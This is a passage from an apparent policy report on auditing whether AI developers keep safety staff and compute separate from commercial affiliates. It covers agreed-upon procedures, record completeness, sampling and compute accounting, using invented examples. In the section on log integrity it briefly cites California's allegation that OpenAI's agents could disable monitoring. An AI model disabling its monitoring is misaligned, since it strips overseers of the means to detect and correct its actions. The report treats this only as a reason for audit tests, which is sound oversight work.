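| Obtain from the developer a list of all staff assigned to its safety department on 30 June 2026. For each person, compare the manager named in the personnel system with the affiliate's staff list for the same date. Report each person whose manager is on the affiliate's list. | We obtained the list, which contained 300 names, and compared each person's manager with the affiliate's staff list. We found that the managers of 298 people were not on the affiliate's list. We found 2 exceptions: employees S-114 and S-207 reported to the affiliate's head of product. Management has represented to us that both were on temporary loan and returned on 14 July 2026.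 |

The finding includes the numbers and identifies each exception, but includes no judgement of how serious the exceptions are. Its last sentence contains only what management told the auditor. Checking whether the two people went back would require another procedure, such as comparing their managers' names again on 31 July.

Management's explanation can change how a reader interprets an exception. In one of the IAASB's specimen reports, the auditor finds that 26 of 37 payments differed from the contracts, and management attributes every difference to a 1% increase in sales tax. The auditor reports both the exceptions and the explanation, and the reader decides whether to accept the explanation.

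The PCAOB's text gives examples of acceptable and unacceptable wording. After inspecting an agreed sample of shipping documents, an auditor may report that none of the dates fell after 31 December, but not that "nothing came to my attention". The second wording omits what the auditor inspected, and readers could mistake it for the conclusion of a review. The auditor should also give the difference between two numbers rather than report that one "approximated" the other.

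Both standards require the auditor to state the report's purpose, warn that the report may not suit any other purpose, and state that the auditor expresses no opinion or conclusion. American reports must also state that the procedures may not cover everything of interest to a reader. Under the international standard, any summary must include a warning that it is no substitute for the full report, and the auditor must keep recommendations clearly separate from the findings. These rules bind the auditor, not the developer, which could still issue a press release covering only the procedures that produced no exceptions.

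Both standards let the auditor issue a report for anyone to read or restrict it to certain readers. Before SSAE No. 19, American auditors had to restrict the report to the parties that had agreed to the procedures, and the PCAOB's older text keeps that rule. The IAASB's reasons for a restriction include confidential information and a higher risk that outsiders will misunderstand the findings. Both reasons could easily apply at an AI developer. Using employee numbers instead of names, as in the specimen above, addresses some of the confidentiality concern. A restricted report could still satisfy a regulator, but it would not inform the public.

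### How independent the auditor must be

The two standards differ sharply on independence. Under the international standard, the auditor must be objective and not let bias, conflicts of interest or other people's influence compromise professional judgement. But the international ethics code sets no independence requirements for AUP engagements. National rules or the contract can add them, and the report must state which requirements applied, or that there were none. In principle, a firm that ran a joint business with a developer could check that developer's firewall, if it could still be objective. Disclosure of the joint business is not on the standard's list of required report contents.

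American auditors must be independent unless a law or regulation requires them to accept the engagement. For AUP engagements, however, the AICPA's ethics rules require independence only from the responsible party, according to the Journal of Accountancy. An accounting firm that earned large consulting fees from the affiliate might qualify if the terms named only the developer as the responsible party, which is another reason to name both companies.

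While the IAASB was revising its standard, Australia's auditing standard-setter, the AUASB, favoured some independence requirements for auditors whose procedures resemble those of an assurance engagement (a review or an examination). Its *Agenda Item 6.2* argues that these requirements could be much lighter.

There is a case for the relaxed international rule, because bias has little room to change a result that any competent auditor would get. But outsiders cannot repeat a procedure on a developer's confidential records, so they have to trust the auditor who performed it. Bias could also affect which procedures the auditor proposes. The IAASB allows the parties to write the independence rules for financial audits into the terms of the engagement, and a developer that hopes to persuade sceptics would do well to accept those rules.

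### Choosing between AUP, a review and an examination

Laws and contracts sometimes call for an "audit" without saying what kind. The Center for Audit Quality (CAQ, 2022), which represents American auditing firms, points out that the engaging party then has to work out which type of engagement would meet the reader's needs, often by asking the reader. The table compares the three types under the American definitions. Its last row gives an example result for the invented developer.

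| | AUP | Review | Examination |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Criteria needed | None for the subject as a whole, but each finding must be objectively checkable | Yes, for the whole claim | Yes, for the whole claim |
| Who judges whether the work is sufficient | The engaging party acknowledges that the procedures suit the purpose, and readers decide whether they are enough for their own needs | The auditor | The auditor |
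| Evidence | Whatever the agreed procedures produce | Enough for limited assurance | Enough for reasonable assurance, a higher level |
| Form of conclusion | Factual findings, with no opinion or conclusion | A conclusion on whether the claim needs any material change to meet the criteria | An opinion on whether the claim meets the criteria in all material respects |
| Invented result | "Of 300 safety staff, 2 reported to a manager at the affiliate." | "We are not aware of any material change needed to the developer's statement that it kept safety staff separate." | "In our opinion, the developer's statement that it kept safety staff separate is fairly stated in all material respects." |

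The lack of settled criteria is a good reason for a developer or regulator to start with AUP. To give an opinion that a developer "kept safety staff separate", an auditor would need a benchmark for how much contact is too much, and developers' promises so far do not include one. EY notes that the revised American standard no longer requires suitable criteria for the subject matter of an AUP engagement. The parties can therefore begin with facts they know how to define, such as who manages whom, and debate the benchmark later.

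An AUP engagement may also be cheaper than an examination, which EY describes as "more extensive and costlier". But the saving depends on the procedures, and the PCAOB notes that these may be more extensive than the auditor would have needed for another type of engagement. Checking every job run on 10,000 accelerators in a year against a list of approved users could well cost more than a modest review.

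A regulator with a narrow question may not need an opinion. If an attorney general wants to know whether any of the 300 safety staff report to the affiliate's managers, a finding that two of them do is a better answer than an opinion that reporting lines are separate "in all material respects", which might not mention the two. American regulators used AUP engagements in this way to check telephone companies and their separate affiliates. A broad question, such as whether commercial pressure affects safety decisions, is harder to break down into such checks. Under the international standard, an auditor who sees that the procedures cannot serve the engagement's purpose should decline it, and may suggest a different type of engagement.

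## Inspecting records: completeness, sampling and trust in logs

An auditor who checks the names of a developer's 300 safety employees against the affiliate's staff list relies on the developer to supply all 300. If the developer leaves out eight people who work mainly for the affiliate, the auditor can check the other 292 correctly and report no exceptions. Tests of computing jobs and model files have the same weakness, because they also depend on the developer to supply the full set of records, called the population, from which the auditor selects items.

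Most of the detailed guidance on checking whether a list is complete comes from the PCAOB's standards for financial audits. Those standards do not govern agreed-upon procedures (AUP) engagements, so a list's completeness might go unchecked unless the parties include that check in the procedures.

### Checking that a list is complete

Sampling a list cannot reveal what someone left off it. The PCAOB's sampling standard, *AS 2315*, gives the example of a company that ships goods without recording the sale. An auditor can find the omission by sampling shipping documents and checking each for a matching sale, but not by sampling the recorded sales.

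To check that a record is complete, a firewall auditor needs a second source that someone keeps for a different purpose. Payroll is a good check on a staff directory because people complain when their pay doesn't arrive. Suppose a developer's directory lists 292 safety staff and its payroll lists 300. The auditor would report the eight employee numbers missing from the directory as exceptions. The cause might be innocent, such as a manager who updates the directory late, but the auditor would still include those eight people in the population for every later test.

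The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group that publishes security guidance, recommends a similar check for AI models. Under its *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026), the auditor obtains an inventory of the models the company developed or changed during the audit period, then compares it with training logs, code repositories and deployment systems. The guidelines are for security audits, but the comparison would also help an auditor find an unregistered model that had reached an affiliate.

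| List to test | Independent source | What a mismatch could mean |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Staff directory | Payroll | The directory omits an employee, or somebody else pays a person who works in the safety department |
| Invoices to the affiliate for accelerators | Records from the scheduler, the program that assigns jobs to machines | The affiliate ran a job that nobody billed, or paid for machines it did not use |
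| Accounts in the identity system, the central register of who may log in | Permissions stored in each code or model repository | Someone created an account directly in the repository |
| Model inventory | Training logs | Someone trained a model and never registered it |

Inspectors should check payroll against the directory to find employees the directory omits. They should also check the directory against payroll to find people the developer does not pay, who could be contractors or staff on loan from the affiliate. A test of separation should detect such loans.

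Agreement between two systems is weak evidence that their records are complete if one supplies the other's data. If the directory copies its names from the personnel system every night, deleting a person from the personnel system removes them from both. The auditor should therefore ask where each source gets its data. Records that the auditor can check against a source outside the company are better still. For example, the auditor can compare a payroll file with the bank's record of salary payments.

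Experienced auditors often do too little to test whether the records they use are accurate and complete. The PCAOB's *Inspection Observations Related to Auditor Use of Data and Reports* (2024) examines the forms on which the regulator's inspectors first notify an audit firm of a problem. In both the 2021 and 2022 inspection rounds, about 17% of these forms described insufficient testing of the accuracy and completeness of company data and similar reports. Some of the auditors had selected items from lists whose completeness they had not properly tested. The 17% is a share of the problems inspectors raised, not of all audits.

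### Where a record comes from

The PCAOB's evidence standard, *AS 1105*, generally treats evidence as more reliable when the auditor obtains it directly than when it comes through someone else. It also treats evidence from a knowledgeable outsider as more reliable than evidence from the company alone, and originals as more reliable than copies.

An employee who exports a job log for the auditor chooses the dates, columns and filters. A filter that drops jobs shorter than an hour could remove hundreds of the affiliate's jobs, even if the employee only meant to make the file smaller. A better method is for the auditor to write and run the query, using a read-only account that can view and copy records but cannot change them. The auditor can then keep the query, the time it ran and the number of rows it returned, so a second auditor can repeat it.

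Read-only access also has a weakness, because one of the developer's administrators decides which records the auditor's account can open. The auditor can check this by inspecting the account's settings and comparing its row count with the count on an administrator's screen. If the developer refuses direct access, the auditor can watch an employee run the query, but this is weaker evidence. The PCAOB warns that an observation covers only the moment when it takes place, and that people may act differently when they are watched.

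Some records, such as a cloud provider's monthly bill, come from outside the developer but reach the auditor through it. When a listed company supplies such a record, its auditor must find out how the company received and stored the file, and must test either the file for changes or the controls meant to prevent them. This rule applies to financial years that begin on or after 15 December 2025, according to a PCAOB (2025) policy statement. A firewall auditor could also ask the cloud provider for a second copy and compare the two. However, the provider may not be neutral if it owns part of the developer, as Microsoft does with OpenAI.

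Logs need protection from the people whose actions they record. An append-only log accepts new entries but prevents anyone from editing or deleting old ones. People who control the underlying storage may still be able to switch this setting off or delete the whole log, so the auditor should find out who has that access. If a separate team holds a copy, it is harder to change the log unnoticed.

Even a perfect append-only log lacks any event that the system never wrote to it. California's allegation that OpenAI's agents could disable monitoring concerns this kind of failure. An auditor can test for it by opening a harmless file at a known time and then looking for the entry. A missing entry would prove that the log is incomplete, but finding it would prove only that logging worked for that file at that time.

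The auditor can also look for gaps by counting the entries for each hour or checking that their serial numbers are consecutive. An hour with no entries on a busy system needs an explanation. The procedure should state in advance that a missing record counts as an exception, because otherwise the developer could avoid a bad result by losing the document. In a financial audit, the PCAOB expects the auditor to consider whether the reason for a missing document casts doubt on the honesty of managers or staff.

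The records an audit needs may be deleted before it begins. If the developer deletes job logs after 90 days, an auditor who arrives in January can see nothing from before October. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) cites 2024 figures that put major model releases about 110 days apart. At that pace, a 90-day log might not cover a launch, and an affiliate has most reason to borrow chips and people in the weeks before one. The parties should therefore agree a longer retention period before the year under test begins.

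### How many records to test

An auditor can test every item, pick particular items, or take a sample. With a random sample, the chance of finding at least one exception follows from a short calculation. Let p be the share of records that are exceptions and n the number of records in the sample. The chance that one randomly chosen record is in order is 1 − p, and the chance that all n are in order is (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of finding at least one exception is therefore:

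1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If 5% of the records are exceptions, a random sample of 59 has a 1 − 0.95⁵⁹, or about 95%, chance of including at least one. The size of the population hardly matters as long as it is much larger than the sample, so 59 records would work about as well for a list of 100,000 as for one of 5,000.

American fuel regulation uses the same arithmetic. An older Environmental Protection Agency rule, reproduced by FindLaw, required a simple random sample of each population "to which agreed-upon procedures will be applied". The later fuel rules, as published on J. J. Keller's compliance site, set a sample of 29 for any population of 66 or more. They also allow auditors to calculate the sample size from 95% confidence, no expected errors and a maximum tolerable error rate of 10%. If 10% of records contain errors, the formula gives a sample of 29 just over a 95% chance of including at least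 one. A 10% error rate may be tolerable in fuel paperwork, but it would be far too high for access to a model that can break into computer networks.

Suppose the invented developer has made 400 access grants, each letting one account open a store of unreleased models. The auditor draws 59 at random and checks whether each has the required approval. If 20 of the 400 grants are improper, the sample has about a 96% chance of including at least one. This is slightly higher than the formula's 95% because the auditor never draws the same grant twice. But if only one grant is improper, the chance of catching it is 59 in 400, or about 15%, even if that grant let an engineer at the affiliate copy a model that the safety staff were still testing.

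| Improper grants among the 400 | Chance that a random 59 include at least one | Random grants needed for a 95% chance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 15% | 380 |
| 5 | 55% | 180 |
| 10 | 80% | 103 |
| 20 | 96% | 55 |

Sampling therefore suits faults that are common and individually minor, such as late paperwork. When a single exception could defeat the purpose of the firewall, the auditor should test every record. The PCAOB tells auditors to examine every item for which they cannot justify the risk of sampling. Under its evidence standard, testing everything may also make sense when software can do it.

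Software can compare the holders of all 400 grants with the affiliate's staff list in seconds, but reading the approvals takes longer. At 15 minutes each, all 400 approvals would take 100 hours, and a sample of 59 would take about 15. A sensible procedure would be to run the comparison on every grant, read the approval for each one held by someone at the affiliate, and read a random sample of the rest. Even a test of all 400 would miss an account that was never on the list of grants, so the auditor would still need the completeness check.

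### What a reader can infer from a sample

If an auditor tests 59 of 400 grants and finds that 3 lacked approval, an agreed-upon procedures (AUP) report gives that result for the 59. It does not have to include an estimate of how many of the other 341 lacked approval.

A reader can make that estimate only if the auditor selected the grants at random from a complete population. In that case, the best estimate is about 20 improper grants among the 400, with a 95% confidence interval of 6 to 53. Even if the sample contained no exceptions, there could still be as many as 18 improper grants at the same confidence level.

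The estimate fails if someone chose the items for a reason rather than at random. An auditor might focus on grants from the week before a launch, which is a good way to find problems. But the PCAOB does not allow auditors to project results from hand-picked items to the whole population, because the other items may be quite different. The estimate also fails if the developer picked the sample or could predict what the auditor would pick.

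Predictable selection is a particular risk in an AUP engagement, because the developer usually sees the procedures in advance. The procedure for bonus agreements described earlier takes every tenth name in order of employee number, so the developer could work out most or all of the 30 names before the auditor arrived and tidy up those agreements. A fixed interval can also coincide with a pattern in the list. If the developer numbered its staff in teams of ten with the manager first, the sample could contain every manager or none. It would be safer for the auditor to take a copy of the full list before drawing random numbers.

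Readers of an AUP report should look for the population size, the selection method and the result of any completeness check. Without these, they cannot generalise a finding of "no exceptions in 59 grants" beyond those 59 grants.

### What the records miss

Commercial influence can leave no trace in the developer's systems, in which case inspecting a larger sample of records would not reveal it. For example, a manager at the affiliate can ask a safety researcher in person for help with a product. Two executives can agree on a release date by text message on their own phones. A researcher may drop an awkward experiment without being told to, after noticing who gets promoted.

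Interviews can fill some of the gaps in the records. An auditor could ask 30 randomly chosen safety staff whether anyone from the affiliate had given them work in the past three months, and report the answers. The PCAOB does not accept employees' statements alone as sufficient evidence that a control works, and staff who fear for their jobs may keep quiet. But if 6 of the 30 said yes, that would be an important finding even if no document supported it. Staff would be more likely to disclose such work in private interviews, with no manager in the room.

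Searching personal phones is harder to justify. The developer may have no legal right to search them, staff would reasonably object, and some messages are deleted automatically. The developer could instead require staff who receive a work instruction on a personal device to copy it into a company system. The auditor could test whether staff had made such entries, but not whether they had entered every instruction.

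Logs can show the effects of an instruction that nobody wrote down. If a manager tells an engineer to move a safety job off its machines, the scheduler still records the move. If the firewall's rules require written approval for every such move, the auditor can count the moves that lack approval. This seems the most promising way to test for informal instructions, but it works only for actions that pass through a logged system, so it would not detect a researcher who chose a safer topic.

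### Inspecting confidential records

The auditor may need to see personnel files, security settings and the names of unreleased models. In their study of internal audit, Gomez and colleagues write that access to technical information such as logs and code improves checks but also increases the risk to security. They list tiered access, clean rooms and time limits among the ways to manage that risk.

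*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) identifies risks in giving outsiders access to test models, including accidental exposure, compromised passwords and access that continues after the work ends. These risks also apply to auditors who inspect records. The report, which Google supported, recommends principles such as giving each person the least access the work requires and sharing as little data as possible.

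Those principles conflict with checking completeness, because an auditor who can open only the 59 selected grants cannot tell whether the list of 400 omits any. A reasonable compromise is to show the auditor a few fields of every record, such as the account number, employer and date, and the full contents of only the selected records. The developer then keeps most of its information confidential, and the auditor can still compare the list with another source.

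In an on-site reading room, the auditor reads documents on the developer's premises and takes no copies away. This protects the documents well but makes the work hard to repeat, because a second auditor would have to trust the first one's notes. The developer could keep a sealed set of everything the auditor read, and the auditor could record a digital fingerprint of each file, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. Staff who fetch the documents learn which ones the auditor has chosen, and if they have a week to produce them, they could use that time to write a missing approval. The auditor should therefore name the items on the day of the visit and note how long each took to arrive.

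Redaction allows documents to be taken off site, but whoever redacts them decides what the auditor can see. If the developer blacks out every name on the access list, the auditor can no longer compare it with the affiliate's staff list. Replacing each name with a code preserves the comparison, as long as each person has the same code in both companies' records. The auditor should also compare a random sample of redacted pages with the originals on site, to check that the developer removed only what the parties had agreed.

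A clean room, in this setting, is an isolated computer on which the auditor runs programs over sensitive data and takes away only the results. It suits logs too large to read by hand. If the developer loads the data, the auditor is again relying on an export and should compare its row count with the live system's. The developer will also want to inspect whatever leaves the room, so the parties should agree beforehand which results may leave, such as counts and employee codes. Otherwise, the developer could withhold an awkward number by calling it a security risk.

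Tiered access gives each member of the audit team a different part of the material. One auditor may see a researcher's transfer papers while another sees the same researcher's account copying a model, and neither connects the two. At least one senior auditor should be able to see both. Time limits on access reduce the harm from a stolen password, but an auditor who finds a gap in a log on the last day cannot investigate it. The access terms could allow a short extension for following up exceptions.

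## Testing whether safety compute is kept separate

Computing power is the easiest safety-relevant resource to count. Every accelerator has a serial number, and software records nearly every job that runs on it. It is harder to agree on which jobs are safety work and what access safety staff are entitled to when other teams want the same machines.

### How a developer allocates compute

A developer groups its accelerators into clusters, which are sets of machines on a fast shared network that can work together on one large task. To use a cluster, an engineer submits a job, which consists of a program, a request such as 64 accelerators for ten hours, and the account the job belongs to. The scheduler checks that the account is within its quota (the most it may use at once), queues the job, and starts the highest-priority job when enough machines are free.

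To run an urgent job sooner, the scheduler can preempt a lower-priority job, which means stopping it and returning it to the queue. The interrupted job later resumes from its last saved copy and loses any work done since. Many schedulers also let teams use each other's idle capacity. If the safety team has a quota of 1,000 accelerators and is using 700, other teams can use the remaining 300 until the safety team wants them back.

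Managers set the quotas, usually as part of a budget. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) reported that OpenAI reassessed its teams' compute budgets every quarter and that researchers could request extra "flex" capacity in between. A developer that rents machines also has accounts with cloud providers, and its finance staff may charge the cost to whichever team or company ran the job.

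| Part of the system | Record it leaves | What an auditor can learn | What the record misses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cluster | Inventory of machines | Which accelerators belong to the safety reserve | Who used them |
| Scheduler | Job log with accounts, machines, times and labels | Who held which accelerators, and for how long | Whether the label is true |
| Quotas and priorities | Settings and their history | How much each team could use, and whose jobs went first | Whether a team could get its full quota |
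| Queue and preemption | Waiting times, interrupted jobs | Whether commercial jobs displaced safety jobs | Jobs that staff never submitted |
| Extra requests | Requests and decisions | How often managers refused the safety team | Spoken requests |
| Cloud accounts | The provider's bills | Hours rented, from a source outside the developer | Which team used a shared account |
| Internal charging | Entries in the accounts | Who paid | Whether the payer was the user |

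The history of the settings matters as much as their current values, because an administrator could lower the safety team's priority in the week before a launch and restore it before the auditor arrives.

### Reserved, used and available capacity

A safety team can have a large quota and still get little work done. Suppose the invented developer gives its safety team a quota of 1,000 accelerators but the lowest priority in the cluster. Before a launch, product jobs preempt each safety job soon after it starts. The quota is still 10% of the cluster, so an auditor who inspected only the quota setting would find nothing wrong.

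Measuring the safety team's compute use is better, but low use could mean either that other jobs displaced the team's work or that the team had nothing to run. High use can also mislead, because a team that used all its machines for 47 weeks of the year and had none for the five weeks around launches would still average about 90% use.

A test of access would count the accelerators that the safety team was entitled to and wanted but did not get. For a given hour, let R be the size of the reserve, U the number of accelerators that safety jobs are using, and W the number that waiting safety jobs have requested. The shortfall for that hour is:

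max(0, min(R − U, W))

If the reserve is 1,000 accelerators, 700 are in use and waiting jobs need 500 more, the shortfall is 300. If the waiting jobs need only 100, the shortfall is 100, and if no job is waiting, it is zero. The month's shortfall is the sum of the hourly shortfalls, measured in accelerator-hours (one accelerator for one hour).

The procedure has to allow for innocent shortfalls. A job that needs 400 accelerators at once may have to wait while 300 stand idle, and some machines will be broken. A larger problem is that staff who expect to wait for days may stop submitting jobs. W then falls to zero and so does the shortfall, although access is as bad as before. The auditor could look for this by comparing the team's approved research plans with the jobs it submitted.

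### OpenAI's 20% pledge

OpenAI made the best-known promise about safety compute in July 2023, when it set up a team called Superalignment to work on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) contains two versions of the promise. In the opening, the company dedicates 20% of the compute it has secured to date to "this effort". Later, it dedicates "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to the problem of superintelligence alignment, and says it expects many teams to contribute.

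OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, after both of its leaders had left. About half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Kahn that it never received close to 20%, and that managers routinely refused its requests for flex capacity. They spoke anonymously, but Jan Leike, one of the two leaders, wrote publicly that the team was sometimes "struggling for compute". daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here’s what OpenAI actually spent*, a summary of a *New Yorker* investigation, gives a second-hand figure of 1% to 2% for the team's share.

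OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's request for comment. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman replied to Leike's criticism on social media. They wrote that the company needed to "keep elevating" its safety work and supported closely testing models in development. The passages Kahn quotes from their reply do not address the 20%.

Whether OpenAI broke the pledge depends on how one reads it. One of Kahn's sources said the company never told the team how to calculate the 20%, and listed several possible meanings. The table applies these meanings to the invented developer, whose 10,000 accelerators provide 87.6 million accelerator-hours a year. The exact split in the last row is illustrative.

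| Reading of the pledge | Accelerator-hours in year one | Total over four years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20% every year | 17.5 million | 70.1 million |
| 5% every year | 4.4 million | 17.5 million |
| 1% a year for three years, then 17% | 0.9 million | 17.5 million |

A team that received 1% of the compute in its first year would have received far too little under either of the steady readings. But if the pledge allowed OpenAI to provide most of the compute in the fourth year, nobody could show before July 2027 that OpenAI had broken it. That reading is hard to defend now that the team no longer exists, unless OpenAI can show that other teams took over its work and compute.

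The denominator is just as unclear, because "secured" could include chips that OpenAI had ordered but not received, or only those it could already use. The words "to date" also fix the amount at a share of what OpenAI had secured by July 2023. If the invented developer promised 20% of its 10,000 accelerators and then grew to 100,000, the promise would still cover only 2,000, or 2% of the new total.

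An auditor could test, for example, a promise to reserve 1,000 listed accelerators for a published list of safety accounts throughout 2027 and to cap the monthly shortfall at 1% of the reserved hours.

### What developers disclose now

The most specific public figures from 2026 concern safety monitoring, not safety research. Anthropic estimated that 6% to 12% of its computing resources went to safety monitoring, depending on the type of research (Ghaffary, *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*). OpenAI said its new safety monitoring required about 20% additional compute (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*).

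These percentages have different bases. If a job takes 100 accelerator-hours and monitoring adds 20, monitoring accounts for 20 of 120 hours, or about 17% of the total. Anthropic's figure already appears to be a share of the total. Each company measured its own figure, and neither figure is a commitment to reserve compute.

Anthropic's prospectus for its stock market listing shows that a financial filing can reveal little about whether safety compute is kept separate. The company spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, of which at most 27% went to serving customers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. Most of the rest went to training, research and internal use, and the breakdown gives no separate figure for safety. Anthropic describes its compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads"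 and does not disclose how it divides it. It also says that customers want more compute than it has, so compute used for safety research could instead be sold to them.

### Reconciling the accelerator-hours

In June 2026, the invented developer's 10,000 accelerators were each available for 720 hours, a total of 7.2 million accelerator-hours. The developer had reserved 1,000 of the accelerators, or 720,000 accelerator-hours, for safety. The auditor's first task is to account for every hour of that reserve.

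| Use of the reserve in June (invented) | Accelerator-hours | Share of the reserve |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Safety accounts | 612,000 | 85% |
| The affiliate's accounts | 36,000 | 5% |
| Idle | 54,000 | 7.5% |
| Under repair | 18,000 | 2.5% |
| Total | 720,000 | 100% |

If the records covered only 700,000 hours, the auditor would report the missing 20,000 as an exception. The parties also have to define "the affiliate's accounts". A sensible definition includes any account that the affiliate pays for or whose holder is on its staff list. If the definition included only accounts the affiliate pays for, an affiliate engineer could avoid detection by using an account that the developer pays for.

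The procedures and findings might then read as follows, with all the facts invented:

| Procedure | Finding |
| --- | --- |
| Obtain the inventory of reserved accelerators for each day of June 2026. Multiply the number on each day by 24 and add the results. Compare the total with the 720,000 accelerator-hours in the developer's statement. | The inventory listed 1,000 accelerators on each of the 30 days. The total was 720,000 accelerator-hours, the same as in the developer's statement. |
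| Query the job log for every job that held a reserved accelerator in June. For each job, multiply the number of reserved accelerators by the hours it held them in June. Compare the account with the list of the affiliate's accounts. Report the total for accounts on that list. | The query returned 48,310 jobs. Accounts on the affiliate's list ran 212 of them, which held reserved accelerators for 36,000 accelerator-hours, or 5.0% of the 720,000 reserved. Management has represented to us that these accelerators would otherwise have been idle. |
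| For those 212 jobs, report the accelerator-hours that fell at times when a job from a safety account was waiting for reserved accelerators. | A safety job was waiting during 27,000 of the 36,000 accelerator-hours. |

The last procedure tests management's explanation, which cannot be complete if safety jobs were waiting three quarters of the time. That result would not prove that the safety team lost 27,000 hours, because some of the waiting jobs may have needed more machines than the affiliate was holding. Even if the reserved accelerators were idle, this developer's rules forbid the affiliate to run any job on them.

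An auditor should report the number of hours as well as the percentage. The same 36,000 hours are 5% of the reserve but only 0.5% of the whole cluster, and a press release could quote the smaller figure. The auditor should also avoid writing that the affiliate "diverted" safety compute, because the word implies intent, which the log cannot show.

Monthly totals don't show how many accelerators the affiliate held at any given time. It could have reached 36,000 hours by holding 50 all month, which the safety team might barely have noticed, or by taking all 1,000 for a day and a half, just when the team needed to finish testing a model before launch. A daily breakdown would show which happened.

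All this depends on a complete job log, but an engineer who bypasses the scheduler and logs in to a machine directly leaves no entry in the log. To look for unlogged jobs, the auditor can compare the 54,000 idle hours with the machines' power readings. An accelerator that drew full power while the scheduler listed it as idle was probably running something.

### Which jobs count as safety work

Jobs run from the developer's own safety accounts used 612,000 accelerator-hours in June. The affiliate ran none of these jobs, but they may not all have been safety work.

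| Type of job (invented) | Accelerator-hours | Reason to count it | Reason not to |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Research on whether models hide their intentions | 250,000 | No current product needs it | The results may later improve products |
| Tests of unreleased models for hacking ability | 110,000 | They inform decisions about release | The developer may have to run them anyway |
| Monitoring of product models in training | 90,000 | It can catch dangerous behaviour | It is part of the cost of training the product |
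| Training a product model to refuse dangerous requests | 162,000 | It protects the public | Customers and regulators expect it |

The developer used 250,000 accelerator-hours for safety, or 3.5% of its cluster, under the narrowest definition of safety compute, and 612,000, or 8.5%, under the broadest. The difference is about ten times what the affiliate used, so stretching the definition would inflate the developer's reported safety compute more than hiding the affiliate's jobs would.

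A safety compute reserve exists to protect work that commercial pressure would otherwise displace. Making a product model refuse dangerous requests is real safety work because it reduces harm, but a company already has commercial reasons to do it. OpenAI made a similar distinction in its 2023 pledge, describing the Superalignment team's work as additional to what it was already doing to make current models such as ChatGPT safer.

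An auditor cannot test whether the company would have run a job anyway. The parties could instead agree on categories of work before the year begins and have the auditor report the compute hours in each. A reader who does not accept refusal training as safety work can then subtract its hours.

The auditor could also trace each job's output and list any job on the reserve that produced a model file later found in the release log. The auditor should not treat every listed job as an exception, because that would penalise safety research for being useful.

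Relabelling is a cruder way to make the numbers look better. An engineer can type "safety evaluation" in the label field of any job, and an administrator can change labels after the event. Several comparisons would help to find such jobs:

- the label when the job started against the label at the end of the month
- the code that the job ran against a list of the safety team's code repositories
- the folder where the job saved its results against the affiliate's folders
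- each safety account's use in the weeks before a launch against its use in an ordinary week

A mismatch is only a reason to check further, since safety staff often borrow code from product teams. If there are few mismatches, an engineer could read each job's settings, but deciding what a job was for takes judgement that an agreed-upon procedures (AUP) report cannot include.

AI agents make it harder to tell who ran a job. Ghaffary reports that Anthropic had more than 30,000 agents doing research and engineering at any one time in August 2026. An auditor cannot match an account holder to the affiliate's staff list if the account holder is a program, so the log must link each agent to a person or project. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) reports that OpenAI now gives research jobs that generate output from a model unique IDs in a central register. An auditor could compare such a register with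 the scheduler's list.

### Shared inference capacity

Accelerator-hours are harder to divide during inference, when a model is answering requests. A server may process a customer's question, an employee's request and a safety test in the same batch on the same accelerator. The scheduler records one long job under the team running the server, and only the request log shows who sent each request.

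The usual way to split the hours is by tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. Suppose 100 accelerators serve a model throughout June, for 72,000 accelerator-hours, and safety tests account for 10% of the tokens. Splitting by tokens assigns 7,200 hours to safety. But writing a token generally takes more computing time than reading one, so the tests' true share is higher if they produce unusually long answers.

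An auditor can recalculate the split from the request log, using a formula the parties have agreed on. The auditor would report whether the developer applied the formula correctly, not whether the formula is fair.

Safety teams also need timely access to compute. If a server handles customers' requests first, a safety test that normally takes two hours might take two days during a busy week, even though it uses the same number of tokens. The auditor could check for this by comparing waiting times for safety accounts and customers in the busiest hours of the month.

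### Hardware leased from a competitor

A developer that rents its accelerators can lose them when a contract ends. Anthropic rents Nvidia chips from SpaceX, which has owned the rival developer xAI since early 2026. According to SpaceX's prospectus, quoted by Willison (2026), the company is training Grok 5 at its Colossus II data centre while renting capacity to Anthropic both there and at the original Colossus.

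Under the May 2026 terms, Anthropic was to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for computing until May 2029, nearly $45 billion in total, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026). After the first three months, either company could end the deal with 90 days' notice. Elon Musk wrote that SpaceX would give Anthropic a reasonable way out, but that "if compute gets super tight" SpaceX might need the capacity back, as quoted in NDTV's *Elon Musk Says SpaceX-Anthropic Deal Has An Expiry Date* (2026).

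The companies have since enlarged the deal. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compares the two companies' filings and finds that by October the maximum had risen to $120.5 billion, at about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX delivers all the capacity. Neither side can give notice until January 2027 under one agreement and March 2027 under the other, after which the 90-day rule applies again. In June, SpaceX told the US securities regulator that if the agreements ended, it could easily pass the capacity to other customers or use it for its own models.

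SpaceX has good reasons not to hurt a competitor by withdrawing computing capacity. It now makes more than half its money by renting computing power to Anthropic and Google, according to Udinmwen (2026), in *'Sell compute because we can’t compete'*. Anthropic also rents from several other suppliers. Nothing public shows that SpaceX has done this, or that Anthropic keeps safety work on SpaceX's machines.

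Still, a developer cannot guarantee a year of safety compute on machines that a supplier can reclaim in 90 days, unless it has replacements. The auditor could list the contract behind each reserved accelerator and the earliest date the supplier could reclaim it. If 600 of the invented developer's 1,000 reserved accelerators were on such a lease, only 400 would be secure for the year. The developer could cover the shortfall by promising to move safety jobs to its other machines within a week of losing any, and an auditor could test that promise.

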